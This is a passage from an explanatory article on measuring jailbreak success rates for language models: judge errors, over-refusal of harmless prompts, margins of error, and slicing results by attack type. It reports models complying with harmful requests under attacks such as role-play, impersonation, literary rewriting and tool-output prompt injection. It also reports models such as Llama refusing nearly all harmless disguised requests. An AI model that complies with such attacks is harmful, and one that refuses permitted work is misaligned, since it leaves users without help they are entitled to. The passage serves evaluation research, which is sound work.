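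Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so their sample left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. Accuracy over a whole study would therefore be better than chance, and their figures can't serve as the TPR and FPR of a full run. They do show that, on difficult cases, a judge can be noticeably more accurate on one model's responses than on another's.

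Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If its errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% has about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. A model that never complied could therefore have a 50-try ASR of about 40%. Schwinn and colleagues tested an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They advise testers to collect several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

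### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation for the expected ASR can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and estimates their error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also marked. The judge must also do better than guessing, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as TPR > FPR.

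The estimate of α is unreliable when the judge is only slightly better than guessing. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so when the two rates are close, a small error in estimating them becomes a large error in α. For the weakest judge in Gao's test, the difference was about 0.05, so an error in the measured ASR would be about 20 times larger in α.

The calibration set should also come from the model whose success rate the tester is correcting. Labelling responses from only one model takes less work, but applying system A's error rates to system B gives a corrected rate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73. The two equally safe systems would then appear 23 points apart, which is worse than the 14-point gap without correction.

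Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed this with real models, though on knowledge questions rather than attacks. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

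Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human marks and gives the judge's marks less weight the worse the judge is. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. When a judge is this poor, it makes sense to find a better judge or have people mark more responses.

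Gao and Schwinn and colleagues also use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. It needs human labels only for the flagged responses. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, it lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But it ignores the successes that a judge misses, so the chat model's rate of 8% barely changes. To catch both kinds of error, testers need people to read some of the apparent failures too. In Cisco's study, for example, a person could easily reread all 44 flagged responses from Claude Opus 4.5, but the main uncertainty is how many successes the judge missed among the other 1,962.

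### Prompts that deserve an answer

Even a perfect judge of compliance will count an answer to a harmless prompt as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues used, and many were harmless. Sent once without any jailbreak, these prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

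Most of the ten prompts on political activities ask whether the model can do something ("Can you generate…?") and give no details of the campaign. A model can say yes without producing anything that violates OpenAI's policy. Meta's Llama 3 replied to some of them by asking for more information, and answered one as if it were about a marketing campaign. It refused the only prompt that clearly called for a violation. These responses are reasonable, but a judge that counts every answer as a success would give Llama 3 a high attack success rate.

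When an attack set includes reasonable questions, using the same prompts for every model doesn't make the comparison fair, because models that answer those questions get a worse score and overcautious models get a better one. Promptfoo suggests running the prompts without any attack first and treating a high success rate as a sign of bad labels or a bad criterion. This check is easy to run, but some models do comply with harmful requests, so a person still has to compare the prompts with the written policy.

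### Refusing everything

A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would have an ASR of 0%, better than any model in Cisco's study. To tell such a program from a model that recognizes harm, the tester also has to send harmless prompts, preferably on the same topics and in the same form as the attacks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this for encoded prompts, which are attacks that disguise the text of a request. They gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, with both sets disguised in the same way.

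| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

On harmful requests alone, Llama ranks first and the other models are almost level. Its responses to harmless requests show that it had stopped distinguishing between the two. In plain text, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Most of the change came from the standard wording that surrounds the disguised text in this kind of attack. When Zhang and colleagues put undisguised harmless requests inside that wording, Llama refused 83% of them.

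One could defend Llama's behavior, since few people have an innocent reason to write in disguised text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether it is justified. The result also depends on the disguise. With a different one, Llama's difference was 18 points instead of zero. All four models are small, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the latest commercial models. But a test without harmless prompts can't detect this behavior in a model of any size.

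Such a test can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through the published stages of its safety training. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a drop small enough to be chance, while the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 points to 46. Judged by attack success rate alone, the model would have seemed no safer, or slightly less safe, when it had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

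Harmless prompts also help to test the judge. No attack can succeed on an ordinary harmless request, yet the jailbreak judge that Zhang and colleagues had planned to use reported a success for 61% to 70% of responses to such requests. On harmful requests, its success rate was almost exactly 100% minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting whether the model answered rather than whether the answer was harmful, so they discarded it and reported only refusals. This check needs no human labels, but it doesn't give the false positive rate that the correction formula requires. The formula needs the rate on failed attacks, which mostly end in refusals, and refusals are easier to mark correctly than helpful answers to harmless questions.

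A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee good protection either. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured unnecessary refusals and harmful answers for 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one test and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1 7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.7% of toxic ones. The two language models used as judges agreed well about unnecessary refusals but much less well about harmful answers, so the rates of harmful answers are less certain.

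Combining the two rates into one score, such as the difference in the table above, loses information. Qwen's difference of 61 points comes from refusing 91% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. A model that refused 61% and 0% would have the same difference, but it would let through 39% of the harmful requests instead of 9%. A children's homework service and a security research team would probably choose differently between these two models, and they need both rates to make that choice.

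## How large a difference between models has to be

Even with a perfect judge and well-chosen prompts, an attack success rate depends partly on luck. Another 2,006 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different count, and so might a second set of responses to the same prompts. Two models' rates therefore have to differ by more than luck could plausibly explain before a reader can conclude that one model resists attacks better.

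Statisticians worked out how to calculate this distance long ago, but people who test language models were slow to use their methods. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Anthropic researcher Miller (2024) observed that developers usually printed the best score in bold without necessarily checking whether its lead could be due to chance. Miller proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on that population, and standard formulas give the likely error. NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks also recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade news site Executive Gov.

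### The margin of error on one rate

If a share p of n prompts succeeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from p − h to p + h, where the half-width h is

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If someone repeated the study many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals from this formula would contain the underlying rate.

Conley and Chang use the same formula. Their largest single-turn half-width is 2.11 percentage points, for Amazon's Nova Lite (p = 0.636, n = 2,006). Nova Lite's interval therefore runs from about 61.5% to 65.7%, which includes Nova Micro's rate of 64.91%. The half-width shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%, so Claude Opus 4.5, with a rate of 2.19%, has a half-width of 0.64 points. Halving any of these half-widths takes four times as many prompts.

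These intervals allow only for the luck of the draw. Judge errors come on top and can be much larger.

### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 have similar single-turn rates in Cisco's study, 2.19% and 2.74%, or 44 and 55 successes. If each model had received its own random set of prompts, the half-width for the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} \approx 0.96 \text{ points}$$

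The gap is 0.55 points, so chance could easily explain it.

But the models probably received the same prompts, which this formula doesn't take into account. An unusually hard set of prompts would raise both rates and leave the difference much the same. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test for this situation. The test uses only the prompts that succeeded against one model but not the other, because the rest give no evidence about which model is safer. If the models were equally safe, about half of the prompts it uses should have succeeded against each.

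Let k be the number of prompts that beat both models. Then 44 − k prompts beat only Claude, 55 − k beat only GPT-5.4, and McNemar's test gives

$$z = \frac{(55-k)-(44-k)}{\sqrt{(55-k)+(44-k)}} = \frac{11}{\sqrt{99-2k}}$$

A difference passes the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96.

| Prompts that beat both (k) | Beat only Claude Opus 4.5 | Beat only GPT-5.4 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 54 | 1.12 |
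| 20 | 24 | 35 | 1.43 |
| 34 | 10 | 21 | 1.98 |
| 44 | 0 | 11 | 3.32 |

The gap passes the z test only if k is at least 34. Exact probabilities are better than z for counts this small, and the exact two-sided test requires k to be at least 37.

For the gap to pass the test, at least 34 of the 44 prompts that beat Claude would also have to beat GPT-5.4. If the models' failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about one prompt. The real number is probably higher, since some prompts are harder for every model to resist. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Hughes and colleagues in which prompts ranked alike in difficulty across different models, though less so for one defended model. But the paper's own main finding suggests that even very similar models can fail on different prompts. An overlap of 34 would be high, so the gap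 seems more likely than not to fail the test.

A table of each model's result on each prompt would settle the matter, which Cisco's published totals can't do. Stanford AIMS hosts such a table, covering 995 prompts and 81 models, for the conversations that the HELM Safety leaderboard reuses from the 2022 crowdworker study. Anyone can use it to count the overlap between any two models. A company that wants to keep its jailbreaks private could publish a table with each prompt replaced by a number. Failing that, it could follow Miller's advice and report the correlation between each pair of models' results, which would let readers calculate the paired half-width. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.68 for the gap to exceed that half-width.

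### Attacks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that attacks are independent. In Cisco's multi-turn data, each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks, and when one succeeds, the others in that conversation may be more likely to succeed too. If so, the roughly 466 attacks per model provide less information than 466 independent attacks would.

If groups have m attacks each and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the half-width grows by a factor of

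$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is 0, the attacks are unrelated and the half-width doesn't change. When ρ is 1, all the attacks in a conversation have the same result, so each conversation counts as a single observation.

GPT-5.4 has a multi-turn rate of 24.68%, and its 95% confidence interval has a half-width of about 3.9 points if the attacks are unrelated. Conley and Chang don't report the correlation between attacks, but a correlation of 0.2 would raise the half-width to 5.2 points, and 0.5 would raise it to 6.7, the same as for about 160 unrelated attacks.

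Correlation between attacks can change the conclusion of a comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 has a multi-turn attack success rate of 16.20%, about five points above the 11.16% of the older Claude Opus 4.5. If the attacks are unrelated, the confidence interval for the difference has a half-width of 4.4 points, so the newer model appears to be less safe. If the correlation is 0.5, the half-width is 7.5 points, and the difference could be chance. Pairing the two models' results goal by goal might narrow the interval, but that requires the detailed results.

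Miller calculated the effect of grouping for Anthropic models on ordinary tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the correct margin of error was three times as large as the simple formula gave. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so testers have to calculate it from their own data. Conley and Chang warn that their half-widths may be too small, but they attribute this to the approximation behind the formula, not to the grouping.

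Single-turn prompts can have the same problem. If an attack set includes ten paraphrases of one request, those ten prompts are a group, even though they are counted as separate trials.

### Small slices

A study's overall rates are usually its most precise numbers, but readers often care more about a subset, such as one model's rate on one kind of harm. These subsets can be tiny. In Cisco's multi-turn data, most combinations of model and harm category have five attacks.

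If none of the five attacks succeeds, p is 0 and the formula gives a half-width of 0, as though the model were certain to resist every such attack. But a model that failed on 52% of such attacks would still resist five unrelated ones about 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval for zero successes in five attempts therefore runs from 0% to 52%. Conley and Chang advise against treating these cells as precise rates and recommend retesting before drawing conclusions from them.

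In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the simple formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, also fails in less extreme cases. They simulated tests with known success rates and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. On small sets of grouped questions, even the corrected formula gave intervals that were too narrow.

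For ungrouped data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate, or a Bayesian one. The exact interval is safe but usually wider than necessary. When none of five attacks succeeds, the Wilson interval extends to 43% and the Bayesian one to 46%. The choice of method therefore makes little practical difference, because five attacks are too few for a useful estimate under any of them. Twenty attacks are not much better. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on healthcare agents, notes that a 20% success rate on 20 attacks has an interval of roughly 8% to 42%.

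To rule out a low failure rate, a tester needs many prompts without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without failing. For a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts. Showing that a model has improved from one low rate to another takes even more evidence. With 520 prompts, zero failures is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so that result hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. Kaur concludes that ordinary test sets can certify safety against common failures but not against very rare ones, for which testers need other evidence.

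### Cisco's three-point rule

Conley and Chang propose that companies check each new release on six high-risk slices, made up of the three most successful attack procedures and the three worst types of content. If the success rate on any slice rises by more than 3 points, the company could hold the release for review. They chose 3 points because that exceeds 2.11, the largest single-turn half-width in their study.

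That half-width is for a single rate on all 2,006 prompts, but the rule compares two rates on a slice. The half-width for the difference between two independent rates is about 1.4 times as large, or 2.98 points on the full set. The threshold is therefore just large enough for the full set and too small for any slice.

Suppose a slice has 100 prompts and both the old and the new release have a true success rate of 30%, so nothing has changed. If the results are independent, the half-width for the difference is

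$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.127$$

Chance alone can move the difference by up to about 13 points in either direction. The rule would hold the new release about 30% of the time on this slice alone. With six independent slices of the same size, it would give at least one false alarm nearly 90% of the time, though the real figure would be lower because the slices share prompts. The rule would also miss a true worsening of 3 points about half the time.

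To bring the half-width down to 3 points without pairing, the slice would need about 1,800 prompts. Pairing the results makes this much easier. If the true rates are equal and the result changes on a share f of the prompts, the half-width is

$$1.96\sqrt{f/n}$$

Kübler and colleagues say that about 10% of results typically change when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. At that rate, the half-width is about 6 points with 100 prompts and 3 points with about 430. A newly trained release would probably change more results than compression does and so require more prompts.

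Kübler and colleagues also use a one-sided test, since a developer checking for damage only needs to know whether the new version is worse. If 10 results out of 100 change, at least nine must change for the worse to be significant at the 5% level. Prompts whose results never change add work without making the test more sensitive, so they suggest leaving out prompts whose results are unlikely to change. A developer who did this could no longer interpret the overall success rate in the usual way.

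With enough data, however, even trivial differences pass a statistical test. Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 points. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, suggest choosing in advance the smallest difference that matters and testing whether the real difference is larger. Three points would be a reasonable choice here. Cisco's rule as it stands is more defensible as a signal to run the slice again with more prompts, since a false alarm then leads only to some extra testing.

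### Fifteen models make 105 pairs

A table of 15 models contains 105 pairs to compare. If all 15 were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would still show a statistically significant difference in about five of them.

Holm's method corrects for this. The analyst sorts the results from the strongest evidence to the weakest and requires the first to pass a level of 5% divided by 105, the next 5% divided by 104, and so on, stopping at the first failure. At the strictest of these levels, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could not pass even if every prompt that succeeded against Claude had also succeeded against GPT-5.4. Many other pairs in the study differ by enough to pass first, so the gap would be tested at a more lenient level, though still one stricter than 5%. Someone who had decided beforehand to compare only these two models would not need the correction.

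The same tests can show how certain a model's place in the ranking is. Neuhof and Benjamini compare a model with each of the others and count how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. Each of the remaining models could rank above or below it. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of such a pair "statistically unresolved".

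In Cisco's multi-turn results, Claude Opus 4.5 has the second-lowest success rate, after Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. If we again assume that each model faced about 466 attacks with a correlation of 0.5 within conversations, and ignore any pairing, seven models are significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and none is significantly better after Holm's correction for the 14 comparisons. Its true place could therefore be anywhere from first to eighth. The models with the highest success rates are easier to place. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, at 88.30%, is almost 15 points above Gemini 3 Pro and comes last even with these wider margins.

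### New prompts or another run

A model's success rate depends partly on chance, through which prompts ended up in the set and through the randomness in the model's responses. Miller shows that the variances from these two sources add, and that sending each prompt several times reduces only the second. In an example with questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, taking two responses per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third. Unlimited responses would cut it by two thirds compared with one response, and only more questions could reduce the rest. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, because that changes the behavior being tested.

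In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the second source on harmful requests. Four small open models each answered 876 requests 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At a temperature of zero, where responses should in theory be identical, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. Requests involving copyright were the least stable, and for these it is less clear what counts as harmful.

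Individual results can change without changing the overall rate much, since some prompts go from success to failure and others do the reverse. A list of the prompts that succeeded against a model once is therefore less reliable than the overall rate. Commercial models may be more or less stable than these four.

Which sources of random error matter depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy has a smaller margin of error because only the randomness in the responses affects it. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

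The two margins can be far apart. GPT-5.4's single-turn rate of 2.74% has a half-width of 0.71 points as an estimate for similar prompts in general. As an estimate for Cisco's own 2,006 prompts, its half-width could be almost zero, if the same 55 prompts would succeed every time, or nearly 0.71 points, if every prompt had the same small chance of success. Cisco counted one attempt per prompt, so the data aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

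Keller and colleagues also recommend the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On 22 language models and three question benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than averaging. It relies on more assumptions about the data than averaging does, though analysts can check some of them.

The population of interest can also be broader than prompts similar to those tested. Neuhof and Benjamini reanalyzed the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each question. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models' ranks were clear. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the average scores stayed the same but the ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have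 been fourth. Harm categories in an attack set correspond to these subjects, so the wider margins of error apply when a customer is worried about a kind of harm that the set doesn't cover.

All these calculations treat the prompts as a random sample. Cisco's team curated its set, so the results can generalize only to other prompts that the team might have chosen in the same way.

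## Locating where attacks succeed

An overall attack success rate can show that one model resists attacks better than another, but a developer can't tell from it what to repair. Analysts therefore divide the results into slices, such as prompts that ask for hate speech or conversations in which the attacker uses role-play, and calculate a separate rate for each.

### Combining several models in one slice

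A slice usually contains results from several models, and there are two ways to combine them. A weighted rate divides all the successes by all the attempts. The alternative is to calculate each model's rate first and then average the rates. If model m has x_m successes in n_m attempts, and there are M models, the two formulas are

$$\text{weighted rate}=\frac{\sum_m x_m}{\sum_m n_m}\qquad\qquad \text{average of rates}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\frac{x_m}{n_m}$$

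If 50 of 100 attacks succeed against one model and 90 of 900 against another, the weighted rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. The unweighted average of the two rates (50% and 10%) is 30%. The weighted rate is lower because 90% of the attempts were against the safer model.

Conley and Chang use weighted rates for all their slices. The two methods agree when every model has the same number of attempts, which is probably true of their single-turn slices and roughly true of their multi-turn ones. Even then, the rate for a slice depends on which models the study includes. The three Amazon Nova models account for more than half of the successful single-turn attacks in Cisco's study, so its single-turn slices reflect the weaknesses of Amazon's models more than those of any other developer's.

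### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco's multi-turn rates vary even more widely than its single-turn rates, from 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. The table shows the eight models whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, with Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
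| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest rise and the second-highest multi-turn rate. Nova 2 Lite went from the fourth-highest single-turn rate to the lowest multi-turn rate. It was practically level with Grok without reasoning in the single-turn test but 80 points lower in the multi-turn test, so a customer who saw only the single-turn results would have treated the two as equals.

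Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule flags Gemini 3 Pro, but it also flags Nova 2 Lite, which has the best multi-turn rate in the study, and it would not flag a model that failed 90% of the time on both tests. The two rates therefore need to be checked as well as the gap between them.

### Do extra turns explain the gap?

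Cisco's data can't establish that giving the attacker more turns caused the change from one test to the other, because the tests differ in other ways too. They use different prompt banks, which may differ in their goals and difficulty. An attempt is also a single prompt in one test and one of several attacks within a conversation in the other.

The number of turns alone can't explain the Nova results. A multi-turn attacker who opened with the single-turn prompts and continued only when they failed would, apart from chance, do at least as well as the single-turn test, because later turns only add opportunities. Yet Nova Lite's attack success rate was almost 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. Those attacks must have differed in some other way that made them easier for Nova Lite to resist. Perhaps they opened more gently or asked for different things.

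The comparison between models is more reliable. If the only difference were that one prompt bank was harder to resist than the other, all the models' rates should move in the same direction, but the rate for Grok without reasoning rose by 54 points while Nova 2 Lite's fell by 26. The two models therefore have different weaknesses, though the data don't show whether the turns, the goals or the wording made the difference.

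A cleaner test would compare attacks with the same harmful goals. *MultiBreak* (2026) did this and found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, although a separate attack program wrote the single prompts. *M2S* (2025), by contrast, condensed whole multi-turn attacks into one prompt each and found that the single prompts often did as well as the original conversations or better. So part of the apparent effect of a conversation may come from what the attacker tells the model rather than from the back-and-forth.

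The attacker's budget also affects how often attacks succeed. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns and retries, and some lost much of their advantage. To isolate the effect of conversation, a comparison should therefore also give the single-turn attacker as many messages as the multi-turn one.

### Which attacks and which content

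Among Cisco's single-turn procedures, Imposter AI had the highest weighted success rate (37.50%), followed by Soft Paraphrase (29.21%) and System Prompts (27.69%). Among content types, hate speech had the highest rate (27.53%), followed by profanity (26.46%) and specialized advice (23.18%).

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn failures are concentrated in a few places. About a fifth of single-turn attacks succeeded across all prompts and models, and the Imposter AI attack succeeded about twice as often. The evidence that failures are concentrated in particular types of content is weaker, since even hate speech is at most about ten percentage points above the overall rate.

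Cisco also suggests that work on the top three procedures could noticeably lower the single-turn rate for most of the models. The effect would depend on how many prompts use those procedures as well as how often they succeed. If 100 of the 2,006 prompts used Imposter AI, blocking all of them would lower the overall rate by 1.9 points. If 400 did, the rate would fall by 7.5 points.

Success rates vary more across the multi-turn categories. Attacks about murder succeeded 61.33% of the time and attacks about bomb threats 3.70%, although both concern violence. Both samples are small, so these rates only help decide what to test further.

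In this study, knowing which model was attacked would help predict success much more than knowing which conversation strategy the attacker used. Of the five strategies, gradual escalation had the lowest weighted success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points apart.

Averages over 15 models naturally vary less than the rates of individual models, so strategies with similar averages aren't necessarily interchangeable. Two strategies with the same average can work on different models. If role-play succeeded 40% of the time on half of the models and 10% on the rest, while escalation did the reverse, both would average 25%.

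Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks and ran all of them on 10 models, with the same harmful requests and the same judge. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average. When they grouped the attacks by how they search for a prompt that works, the groups' average success rates ranged from 49.4% to 60.3%, about as narrow a range as for Cisco's strategies.

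The groups' success rates were much further apart on individual models. Against GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many candidate prompts succeeded 50.9% of the time, while attacks that revise a prompt using the model's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time. Against GPT-4, the rates were 45.0% and 71.5%. Attacks that use the model's replies had the highest average success rate over all 10 models, so a developer who relied on that average would have started with the wrong group for GPT-5.1.

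An average over attacks can also hide a severe weakness. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean attack success rate of only 9.13%, and half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 had a mean of 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. Its mean is about three times as high as GPT-OSS-120B's, but the two models are much more alike against someone who can try all 30 attacks and keep the best.

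### How the mix can reverse a ranking

An overall rate is an average of the slice rates, weighted by each slice's share of the attack set. Changing these shares can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, even if neither model's behavior changes. In the table below, model A is better on the first slice and model B on the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on slice 1 | 5% | 15% |
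| ASR on slice 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Overall, with 80% of attacks from slice 1 and 20% from slice 2 | 12% | 16% |
| Overall, with 50% from each | 22.5% | 17.5% |

Model A looks safer with the first mix and model B with the second. They look equally safe when exactly two thirds of the attacks come from slice 1. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make the comparison more precise for that mix, but the reader may care about a different one.

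If one model has a lower attack success rate than another on every slice of the attack set, its overall rate is lower whatever the mix of slices. Otherwise, changing the mix can reverse the order, though sometimes only an extreme mix would. If a company blended Cisco's two tests into one score, Claude Opus 4.5 would beat Nova 2 Lite unless the multi-turn test made up more than about 90% of the score.

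Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* how much the mix of prompts can matter. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests from MLCommons's benchmark in literary, philosophical and similar styles while keeping the harmful goal. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones had an overall success rate of 55.75%. The second figure matches the average of the 31 model rates. The weighted rate for the rewritten prompts is 55.14%, presumably because some models contributed fewer responses.

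Based on the weighted figures, the overall attack success rate would be about 9% for a set in which one prompt in ten is rewritten, and about 29% for a set in which half are. Both sets would cover the same kinds of harm and could have the same title.

The size of the jump depends partly on the judging. Three language models judged each response by majority vote, with instructions to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. A long discussion of a difficult text may leave a judge uncertain more often than a plain refusal does. Galisai and colleagues don't report testing harmless requests in the same styles, which would have helped to check this. Still, the judging can't easily account for the differences between models. Attack success rates on the rewritten prompts ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

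The published results also contain a real case like that of models A and B. Galisai and colleagues sort 15 harm categories into three risk areas from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Twelve, including violent crimes and defamation, fall under "harmful manipulation", and only one falls under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| | GPT-5.4 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
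|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation (12 categories) | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Cyber offence (2 categories) | 19.1% | 31.6% |
| CBRN weapons (1 category) | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| Published overall rate | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Overall, if the three areas counted equally | 24.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 Mini is three points ahead when each harm category counts about equally, and almost three points behind when each area of risk counts about equally. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is safer overall. The difference on weapons is much larger, though each model's rate there comes from only about 45 responses. A customer concerned mainly about weapons would learn more from that row than from either total.

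A model that ranks first in broad areas of risk may not do so in every narrower category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate, or ties for it, in all three areas of risk, so it would come first however they were weighted. But another model did better in some of the 15 categories. On legal advice, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 9.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 19.5%. Each category has so few prompts that this difference could be due to chance, but Sonnet might not come first under every weighting of the categories.

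Unlike Cisco, Galisai and colleagues found that failures were spread widely across types of harm, with weighted rates between 54% and 58% in all three areas of risk. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cisco's prompts combine many procedures with many subjects, while Galisai and colleagues applied the same few kinds of rewriting to every subject. If a kind of rewriting works on most harmful requests, it will produce failures across all subjects.

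### Where the attack enters

Results for attacks on agents (models that can use tools such as email or a bank account) can also be broken down by where the attacker's instructions appear. An attacker with no direct contact with the model may hide instructions in material that the agent reads, a method known as prompt injection. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters by putting identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. They kept the tasks, the tools and the rule for counting a success the same.

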